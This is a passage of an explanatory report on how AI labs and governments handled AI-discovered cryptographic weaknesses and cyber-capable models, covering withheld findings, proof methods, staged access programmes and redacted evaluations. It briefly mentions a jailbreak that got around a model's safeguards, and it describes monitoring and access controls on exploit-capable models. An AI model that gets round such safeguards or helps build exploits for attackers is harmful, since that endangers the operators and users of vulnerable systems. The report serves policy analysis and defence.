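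Many readers assumed that the statement referred to the lattice results. The wording allowed that reading because ML-KEM is also in use, protecting about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare. On 3 December the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery concerned other algorithms and was "new" and "valid". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse wouldn't say which algorithms were affected or whether an attack would need a quantum computer, and he referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

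In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI identified themselves as the companies involved. They confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses mentioned in the government's announcement while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers.

| | Lattice results | Withheld discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
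| Affects | The kind of lattice behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Some cryptography now in use, not NIST's post-quantum standards |
| Known to have heard early | Several outside cryptographers and the US government | The US and British governments and Cloudflare |
| Needs a quantum computer | Yes | Not public |
| Cost of an attack | Published, far beyond reach | Not public, but "no immediate threat" |
| Method | Published | Withheld |
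| Date of discovery | Found before 16 November | "Recent months", exact dates withheld |

The companies have given no date for publishing the rest. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop attacks on common cryptography. They also plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they intended. This plan is more informative than the reassurance because such a move is expensive.

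The official descriptions of the danger differ in tone. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the NSA, in a separate notice on 2 December, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both descriptions could be accurate, because an attack that only a rich government could afford, or that is still a few years away, would worry the owner of a military network more than a bank customer. Whitehouse similarly expected the threat to remain a national security matter rather than a criminal one.

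#### What outsiders have guessed

Within days, clues began to emerge about which methods were affected, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the main ones. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that his company had been briefed and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Filippo Valsorda inferred from the algorithms singled out in the NSA's new guidance that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him that P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was broken.

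None of this is confirmed. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance doesn't describe any of the listed algorithms as weakened, and that none of them had been approved for national security systems. Schneier also warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. The best published attack on P-256 takes about 2^128 steps. A cryptographer would call the curve broken if someone found an attack that took 2^100, even though that would still require more computing power than almost any attacker could obtain.

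### Whether the details should stay secret

A replacement for the weak methods exists, but most operators haven't finished installing it. If the companies published the attack now, anyone able to run it could use it on the remaining systems for years. Prince told his followers that the researchers had given the industry time to act before any techniques became public, according to TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026). Operators can start upgrading without knowing the details of the attack, because the main advice is to move to post-quantum cryptography whichever older method is weak.

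That advice is less useful to an operator who can't replace everything at once. A bank might have web servers that use elliptic curves, an old payment system that uses RSA, and only enough staff to replace one this year. If only 256-bit curves are weak, it should start with the web servers. Soghoian worries that operators who don't know where the danger is will rush, and that hurried changes will take important systems down. NIST could have guided them, but it named no algorithms in its short statement of 3 December. It expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards after assessing "the recent research results reported by Anthropic", which Soghoian takes to mean the lattice papers.

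Outside experts also can't check the claim, and such claims can be wrong. In 2026 Daniel Simon openly published a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems that, if correct, would have been far more serious than Anthropic's. By 15 August three other researchers had proved that the algorithm could not work and that no repair to Simon's analysis could fix it (*Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems*, 2026). The December discoveries are better supported, since two companies found weaknesses separately and the NCSC calls the discovery valid. But outsiders still can't judge how much an attack would cost or whether the official advice is proportionate to it.

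Britain learned of the weaknesses through an intelligence partnership, but nothing public shows that Brazil, India or most of Europe heard before the announcement, even though their citizens use the same cryptography. The NSA also reads foreign communications, so it may benefit if other countries are slow to switch. The equities process exists to weigh that kind of conflict, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone has applied it here. The NSA may also have already known about the weaknesses. Soghoian raises this question, but only people with access to classified information could answer it.

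#### Stopping the research

The NSA seems to want control over later discoveries too. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report citing two unnamed sources, describes proposed rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give the agency a first look at significant findings. According to the sources, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused AI cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October. Reuters couldn't establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them.

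OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and defended the government's role in deciding "who sees what when". His argument is somewhat persuasive for a working attack, because a company has no good way to judge which foreign governments to trust with one.

This argument is much weaker when applied to a general pause. The two companies' separate discoveries suggest that others with similar models could find the same weaknesses, and one Reuters source mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. A pause would also stop the work that would show which methods hold up. CIRG had asked the labs for this information, including what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Requiring clearances would exclude many foreign experts who could check the work, and one source said that some might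 even lose access to their own work.

Keeping the attack method secret while operators switch seems justified, but keeping the names of the affected algorithms secret is harder to defend for long, because determined attackers have read the same public clues and will test the few common algorithms anyway. The companies and the government could name the affected algorithms and give a rough cost of attack once the largest providers have switched, with a fixed date so that the secrecy isn't repeatedly extended. The date would have to allow for small operators, who may need longer than Anthropic, which can switch by mid-2027.

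### Proving that a finding existed on a certain date

A finder can also give outsiders some evidence without revealing the weakness, by publishing a hash like those in Anthropic's ledger of software flaws. With SHA-256, a common choice, this fingerprint is always 64 characters, however long the document, and changing one letter of the document gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the fingerprint or to produce two documents that share it. A finder could use it for the libharrow flaw as follows:

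1. Write a full report and add a long random string at the end.
2. Compute the hash of the whole document and publish it, ideally somewhere that an outside party dates and archives.
3. Keep the document unchanged until the fix is out.
4. Publish the document, random string included. Anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the one from step 2.

If the two match, the finder must have had that exact document by the date of the hash. Without the random string, an outsider could guess likely sentences, such as "P-256 has a classical attack", hash each one and look for a match.

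When Anthropic publishes the document behind an entry in its ledger, the earlier hash makes it harder for the company to exaggerate what it had found.

The hash doesn't show that the flaw is real. A finder could commit to nonsense and never open the entry, or commit to twenty contradictory guesses and open only the one that turns out to be right. Readers should therefore look at how many entries the finder eventually opens. The hash also gives only the latest possible date of discovery, since the finder may have known for months before publishing the hash, and it doesn't show who else had heard about the flaw.

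The joint statement of 5 December contains no hash. Including one would have revealed nothing to attackers, provided that the hashed document contained a random string. Years later, the public could have used the hash to check what the companies knew at the time and judge whether the secrecy had been reasonable.

### Proving that an attack works

A finder with a practical attack on an elliptic curve could prove it by answering a public challenge. On such a curve, a private key is a secret number *d*, and the public key is the point *Q* = *dG*, meaning a fixed point *G* added to itself *d* times. Computing *Q* from *d* is quick, but finding *d* from *Q* should be impractical. Several outsiders could jointly choose a random *Q* so that none of them knew its *d*. If the finder replied with the right *d*, anyone could verify it without learning the method.

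But if the attack needs 2^100 steps, the finder can't complete a full-size challenge. The finder could solve challenges on smaller curves to show that the attack is faster than the best published method, though outsiders would have to guess how much of that advantage remains on larger curves.

If *Q* is the real key of a website, publishing *d* would let anyone impersonate the site. A zero-knowledge proof lets the finder show that it knows *d* without revealing it:

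1. The finder picks a fresh random number *u* and sends the point *U* = *uG*.
2. The checker tosses a coin and asks for either *u* or *u* + *d*.
3. The finder sends the number, which we can call *s*. The checker confirms that *sG* equals *U* in the first case, or *U* + *Q* in the second.

Someone who doesn't know *d* can prepare for one of the two questions but not both, because anyone with both answers could subtract them to get *d*. A bluffer therefore passes each round half the time, and passes 40 rounds in a row about once in a trillion attempts. The checker never sees both answers for the same *u*. The sums wrap around at a fixed large number, so *u* + *d* looks random and reveals nothing about *d*.

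The same idea works for almost any computation. For libharrow, the parties would agree on a public program that unpacks an archive and checks whether the library writes past the end of its buffer. The finder would then prove that it has an archive that causes this, without revealing the archive. Researchers have built such proofs for real software flaws, including Heartbleed, though only after the flaws were public. For a secret attack on an encryption method, the public program could run the attack on small random challenges and count the steps.

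| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | The finder had this document by this date | Whether the document is true |
| Public challenge | The finder can break this example | How the attack works, and often whether it works at full size |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The finder has a secret that passes an agreed test | How the finder got the secret, and whether the test was a good one |

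A lab could use a zero-knowledge proof to convince sceptics that it isn't exaggerating a weakness, but many efficient proof systems depend on elliptic curves. If the weakness is in those curves, someone who can exploit it might be able to forge the proof, so the lab should use a system that relies only on hash functions.

A challenge or a proof would also normally reveal which method is weak, and the companies and the government have chosen to keep that secret. As long as they do, a panel like CIRG could examine the attack in confidence and publish its own judgement of how urgent the danger is. Outsiders would have to trust the panel, so its members should come from several countries and be free to disagree with the NSA in public.

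## Who is told, and given access, when a model itself is dangerous

Anthropic and OpenAI found the withheld cryptographic weaknesses with models they had not released. Anyone else who could use those models might find the same weaknesses, along with many ordinary software flaws. A lab with such a model has to decide who should know what it can do and who may use it.

### How a capability differs from a flaw

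A capability is something a model can do, such as finding an unknown flaw and building a working exploit for it. Nobody can patch a capability the way libharrow's two volunteers can patch a flaw in libharrow. The developer can train its model to refuse attackers' requests, but this doesn't affect an equally capable model that another company trains later. There is also no single affected vendor to tell, because the capability threatens everyone who runs flawed software.

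Hearing about a capability helps an attacker less than hearing about a flaw. Someone who learns about the malformed archive could attack libharrow that day, but someone who learns that a model can find such flaws still has to gain access to it or train one as good. Sharing access is therefore more dangerous than sharing news of what the model can do. But a lab can take back access, unlike knowledge of a flaw. While the model runs on computers the lab controls, the lab can watch for misuse and cut people off.

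Developers give up this control when they release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Users can remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring, and the developer can't recall the copies.

Under staged access, a lab gives a capable model to selected users before releasing it more widely. Their head start ends when attackers can use an equally capable model.

### How long the head start lasts

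The research group Epoch AI has estimated how far open-weight models trail in cybersecurity. Its researcher Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported in October 2026 that the best of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested older models in the summer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. On general ability the gap is smaller, at about three months in December according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

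These figures describe past models, and open-weight models may take longer to match a sudden jump in capability. AISI measured unusually large jumps in April 2026 from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match them as quickly. The head start can also end early if a rival releases an equally capable closed model with weak safeguards, or if someone steals the weights.

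By November there were signs that time was running out. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an Epoch test in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each, from patches that had not yet reached users. The test shows that attackers no longer need a restricted model to turn patches into exploits, which is an important part of their work. It doesn't show that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview, because starting from a patch is easier than finding an unknown flaw.

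A six-month head start is not long for defenders either. At the 87-day pace in the Moody's data, an operator could install a couple of rounds of fixes in that time, but would struggle if there were thousands of fixes to install.

### Project Glasswing's partners and their secrets

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It judged that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. In May it said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. It planned to develop better safeguards on a less dangerous model while defenders used Mythos Preview to fix their software.

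Anthropic named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It described the others only as more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software infrastructure. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme. This selection roughly follows the principle of first telling those who can prevent the most harm.

The first agreements kept findings inside the programme. According to Quartz, Anthropic said the partners had asked for this because they feared exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that the company told Reuters there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA", but acknowledged that partners' agreements contained confidentiality protections. Findings may still have spread further than the terms allowed, because Quartz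 had already reported that large banks were passing them to community and regional banks.

In May, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. He encouraged OpenAI and other competitors to take the same view. Anthropic had begun sending partners new terms the week before, so his letter can't have prompted them. Regulators had been pressing privately for the same change, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

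Under the new terms, partners may share findings, tools and code with other companies' security teams, government agencies, industry bodies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public, as long as they follow coordinated disclosure norms.

The change was right, because the original terms restricted the sharing of lessons and methods that would have helped other defenders at little risk, as well as unfixed flaws. But the new terms permit sharing and don't require it, so a small bank still depends on a large one, often a competitor, choosing to warn it.

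### From fifty organisations to verified individuals

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. The common criterion, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), was that a successful attack on the organisation's codebase could be catastrophic. For most partners, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

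A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block much security work, and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for approved users. In August it let more defenders use Mythos 5's abilities through security companies' products, as ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes. On 6 October it opened its current Mythos models to anyone who qualifies for one of three tiers, under the rules in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

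| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | Authorised break-in tests, building exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
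| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

One of libharrow's volunteers could now get Defense Access with a passport, a paid account and a description of their security work. A small, little-known testing firm can qualify for the middle tier if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. Anthropic generally keeps users' data so it can look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

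These rules are much fairer than the original selection, but they came late. The table below counts from 7 April and assumes an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview after either four months (AISI's shortest lag) or seven months (Epoch's longest).

| Who gained access | Date | Head start with a four-month lag | Head start with a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First partners | 7 April | 4 months | 7 months |
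| About 150 more organisations | 2 June | 2 months | 5 months |
| Verified individuals and other applicants | 6 October | None | 1 month |

The real differences were a little larger, because many of the first partners had used the model for several weeks before the announcement, while the June group had to meet security requirements before starting. People who joined in October also got a stronger model than Mythos Preview, which gave them a separate head start. Outsiders could already find many flaws with public models. Still, the organisations with the most security staff had months longer to prepare than an independent researcher did.

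### How OpenAI's approach differs

OpenAI launched Daybreak, its own programme for defenders, in May. People and organisations that pass the checks for Trusted Access for Cyber can use GPT-5.5 for security work. A limited group can use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests and comes with stricter verification and monitoring.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 publicly but restricted what most people could do with it, whereas Anthropic at first withheld the whole model. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) argues that frontier defensive capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few".

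OpenAI's test scores suggest that the extra checks mainly guard the ability to build exploits. On ExploitGym, where a model has to turn known flaws into working exploits, the restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, scored 39.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 26.0%. The gap was smaller on CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce known flaws, with scores of 85.6% and 81.8%. Stricter checks on exploit building seem sensible because attackers always need working exploits, while defenders need them only sometimes.

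OpenAI's approach reaches more defenders sooner, but it relies on safeguards that attackers can try to get around. Anthropic's original approach relied more on choosing trustworthy users and protecting their accounts. The two approaches have since converged. When Anthropic split Fable 5 from Mythos 5 in June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) noted that OpenAI was already using a similar two-tier system.

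Both companies also reach smaller organisations through intermediaries. OpenAI lets security firms build GPT-5.5 into their products, so customers benefit without using the model directly. This helps a clinic with no security staff more than direct access would, if the clinic can afford the product. By late June, OpenAI had also arranged access for Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions.

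### Objections to a company choosing

Bruce Schneier and David Lie made the main criticisms of Glasswing ten days after its launch, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* on Schneier on Security. They thought it sensible for the largest vendors to get access first and believed Anthropic was trying to act responsibly. But they objected that a private company was making "unilateral decisions" about which infrastructure to defend first, and that the people its mistakes would harm had no say.

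They also doubted that fifty companies had the right expertise. Models tend to do best on widely used code of the kind they were trained on. An attacker who knows medical devices or factory controls could guide the model through unfamiliar code, while the specialists who might defend those systems had no access to it. Anthropic's June expansion into healthcare, power and water partly addresses this, though Anthropic favoured organisations whose failure would affect huge numbers of people.

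Another complaint was that outsiders couldn't check the claims. Anthropic had published impressive examples but not how often the model raised false alarms. In May it reported that outside reviewers had confirmed about nine in ten of the serious findings they examined, and it cited tests by AISI and others. It also reported that Cloudflare's team considered the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* adds that the model still gave Cloudflare many false positives, especially in C and C++ programs. Both can be true if human testers are often wrong too. The evidence now shows that the capability was real, but not how much checking a typical user has to do.

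Schneier and Lie also cited Aisle's experiment with small public models, but Aisle had shown its models the relevant code. In a more informative comparison by Cloudflare, other frontier models found some of the same bugs in the company's systems but failed to turn them into usable exploits. So withholding Mythos Preview probably did more to delay new exploits than to keep flaws hidden.

The objection to private selection has the weakest answer. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios. Well-connected companies are usually better at lobbying. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do such work, but in October Anthropic was still deciding most applications itself.

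#### When a government decides instead

Government control can also go wrong. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, so American defenders lost access too.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company said other public models could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak. This is one side's account, and the government may have known more than it disclosed. But nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model, and outsiders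 cannot challenge an order that gives no reasons.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. The same standard would improve its own decisions about who gets access. Anthropic already publishes its criteria and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. It could also let them appeal to someone outside the company, and publish how many applications it rejects and from which kinds of organisation.

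### Who should hear before release

Before a lab decides who can use a dangerous model, it has to decide who should know that the capability exists. Most groups with a claim to be told early don't need access to the model.

| Group | What it can do with early notice | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Check the lab's claims and test its safeguards | The model, with and without safeguards | The lab may limit what they publish |
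| Governments | Warn operators and plan a response | Test results and some access | Agencies may use the model for attacks |
| Rival labs | Strengthen safeguards on their own next models | A description of the capability and how to test for it | They may race to copy it |
| Critical industries | Clear old fixes, hire staff, then scan their own code | A general warning, then access | Members gain an advantage over competitors |
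| The public | Prepare, and question the lab's decisions | A general description | Some alarm, and publicity for the lab |

Evaluators should be told and given access first, because everyone else would otherwise be responding to an unchecked claim by a company that benefits from sounding impressive. Governments can then prepare warnings while the lab selects its first users. Rival labs are the hardest case. If one is about to release a similar model, telling it which misuse to test for could prevent a disaster, but it doesn't need to know how the first lab trained its model. Even learning that the capability is possible may encourage rivals to invest in it.

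The public should learn that a model is dangerous no later than the day the first large group of users gets access. By then thousands of employees may know, so the news will probably leak anyway, and a general description doesn't give attackers the capability. An announcement also lets people outside that group start preparing. Anthropic's April announcement did this reasonably well. In the following weeks the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in bank executives to discuss the danger, and the governor of the Bank of England asked Anthropic to brief international financial regulators.

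The American executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary framework in which government agencies help decide whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the agencies can then have access to the model for up to 30 days before the developer's trusted partners do, and can help choose those partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

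During a full 30-day review, defenders wait while rival developers keep working. If an open-weight model of equal capability is six months away, the review uses up about a sixth of the defenders' head start. Agencies could avoid much of this delay by letting the vendors of the most exposed software start work when the review begins.

Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants Congress to make the order's protections mandatory, as Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports. A mandatory review would stop a careless developer from opting out. But the framework reportedly doesn't cover open-weight models yet, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. That is a serious gap, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it has been released,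 and American law may not reach the foreign companies that release many of the best ones.

### A clearinghouse for capabilities

A more general plan predates Mythos by almost two years. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) adapts vulnerability disclosure to capabilities that could cause serious harm but may also help defenders. It proposes an information clearinghouse, the coordinator, between the people who discover a capability and the people who can respond to it. A model like Mythos Preview would go through it roughly as follows:

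1. A finder, such as the lab or an outside evaluator, gets evidence that the model can build exploits without human help.
2. The finder sends the evidence to the coordinator, either voluntarily or because a law requires it.
3. The coordinator decides whether the report is noteworthy.
4. If it is, the coordinator passes it to defenders, who could include government agencies and private companies.
5. The defenders analyse the capability further and respond, for example by warning hospitals or testing safeguards.

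The plan aims to give the American government, AI developers and others an overview of dangerous capabilities and as much time as possible to respond. The overview may be the most valuable part, because a single lab can't know how close its rivals are. A coordinator that received similar reports from three labs in a month would know that the head start was nearly over.

The central store would hold a guide to what every lab's best model can do, so it would attract spies as well as thieves. Gold Eagle's critics raised the same worry about a store of unfixed flaws. A capability report could be less sensitive if it described test results and left out training methods and working exploits. The fifth step is a harder problem, because maintainers who receive a flaw report know what to fix, while a hospital that hears about a capability may learn only that it should speed up work it was already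 struggling to do.

### What the law requires now

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, contains part of such a system. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using models internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

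The internal-use summaries come closest to giving early warning of a capability, because they can cover a model before its release. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires potential harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage, and for cyberattacks it covers a model acting without meaningful human oversight. A model that helps a criminal at every step could fall outside that definition. So could a very capable model that its developer trained with less computation. The law may not last in its present form. In June, the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

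Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and lists cyberattacks among the risks that developers must assess. A signatory normally has to give the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time it puts the model on the European market, and usually has to involve independent evaluators. It must report major disruption to critical infrastructure within two days and a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, within five.

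Neither set of rules would have required Anthropic to tell power companies or open-source maintainers about Mythos Preview in advance. The private reports go to officials, who decide whether to tell anyone else. Incident reports come too late to provide a head start, because they are filed after something has gone wrong.

### METR's redacted assessment

Evaluators can publish conclusions about a capability without revealing everything they saw. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, did this in November 2026 after studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

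According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR could also freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it added a table describing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

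Those rights made the partial disclosure useful. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Readers of the public version could not have known the figure was so close to two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

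But outsiders cannot properly check METR's judgement. A British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions in late November, and Anthropic refused to provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, accepted in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called the decision a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

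The reason for secrecy is plausible, since a rival could copy a research method much faster than invent one. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, as White's letter acknowledges, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive matters. Anthropic has given no date for releasing the evidence.

Future agreements could let the evaluator label each redaction as protecting safety, business or both, and require the company to review the redaction after a year. SB 53 similarly requires developers to describe and justify, as far as they safely can, any redactions in the documents it covers, and to keep the original text for five years. A second evaluator, or a few officials with no stake in a rival lab, could read the evidence in confidence and publish whether they agree with METR.

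### What embargo practice can contribute

CERT/CC's test, based on what each party needs to do in response, works well for model capabilities. A hospital may need a warning and a budget, its software supplier may need the model, and neither needs to know how the lab trained it. Published criteria for choosing members matter even more than in an ordinary embargo, because members get to use the model for months instead of getting a few days' notice of one flaw. A lab can also publish a hash of its test results when it first finds a capability, then release the results later to show when it knew.

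The usual 90-day disclosure deadline works poorly for dangerous models. No vendor can patch a capability, and it would be reckless to release a dangerous model because 90 days had passed without anyone making it safe. Long silence is also harder to justify than for a flaw, since people who haven't been told lose time to prepare, while attackers would gain relatively little from learning about the model.

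A lab could set deadlines for widening access instead. If it expected an open-weight model to match its own in six months, it might admit the largest vendors at once, other critical organisations and the main open-source distributors within a month, and every verified defender within three months. The last group would then have about three months of access before the open-weight model appeared. If that model arrived early, or someone stole the lab's weights, the lab would give defenders access immediately, much as the parties to an embargo publish their advice when it is broken.

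Checking thousands of applicants that quickly would cost money, and some would misuse the model. The lab can limit that damage by starting new users with defensive tasks and watching for abuse. It can't take back an exploit that somebody has already built, so the ability to write exploits should spread more slowly than the ability to find and fix flaws.
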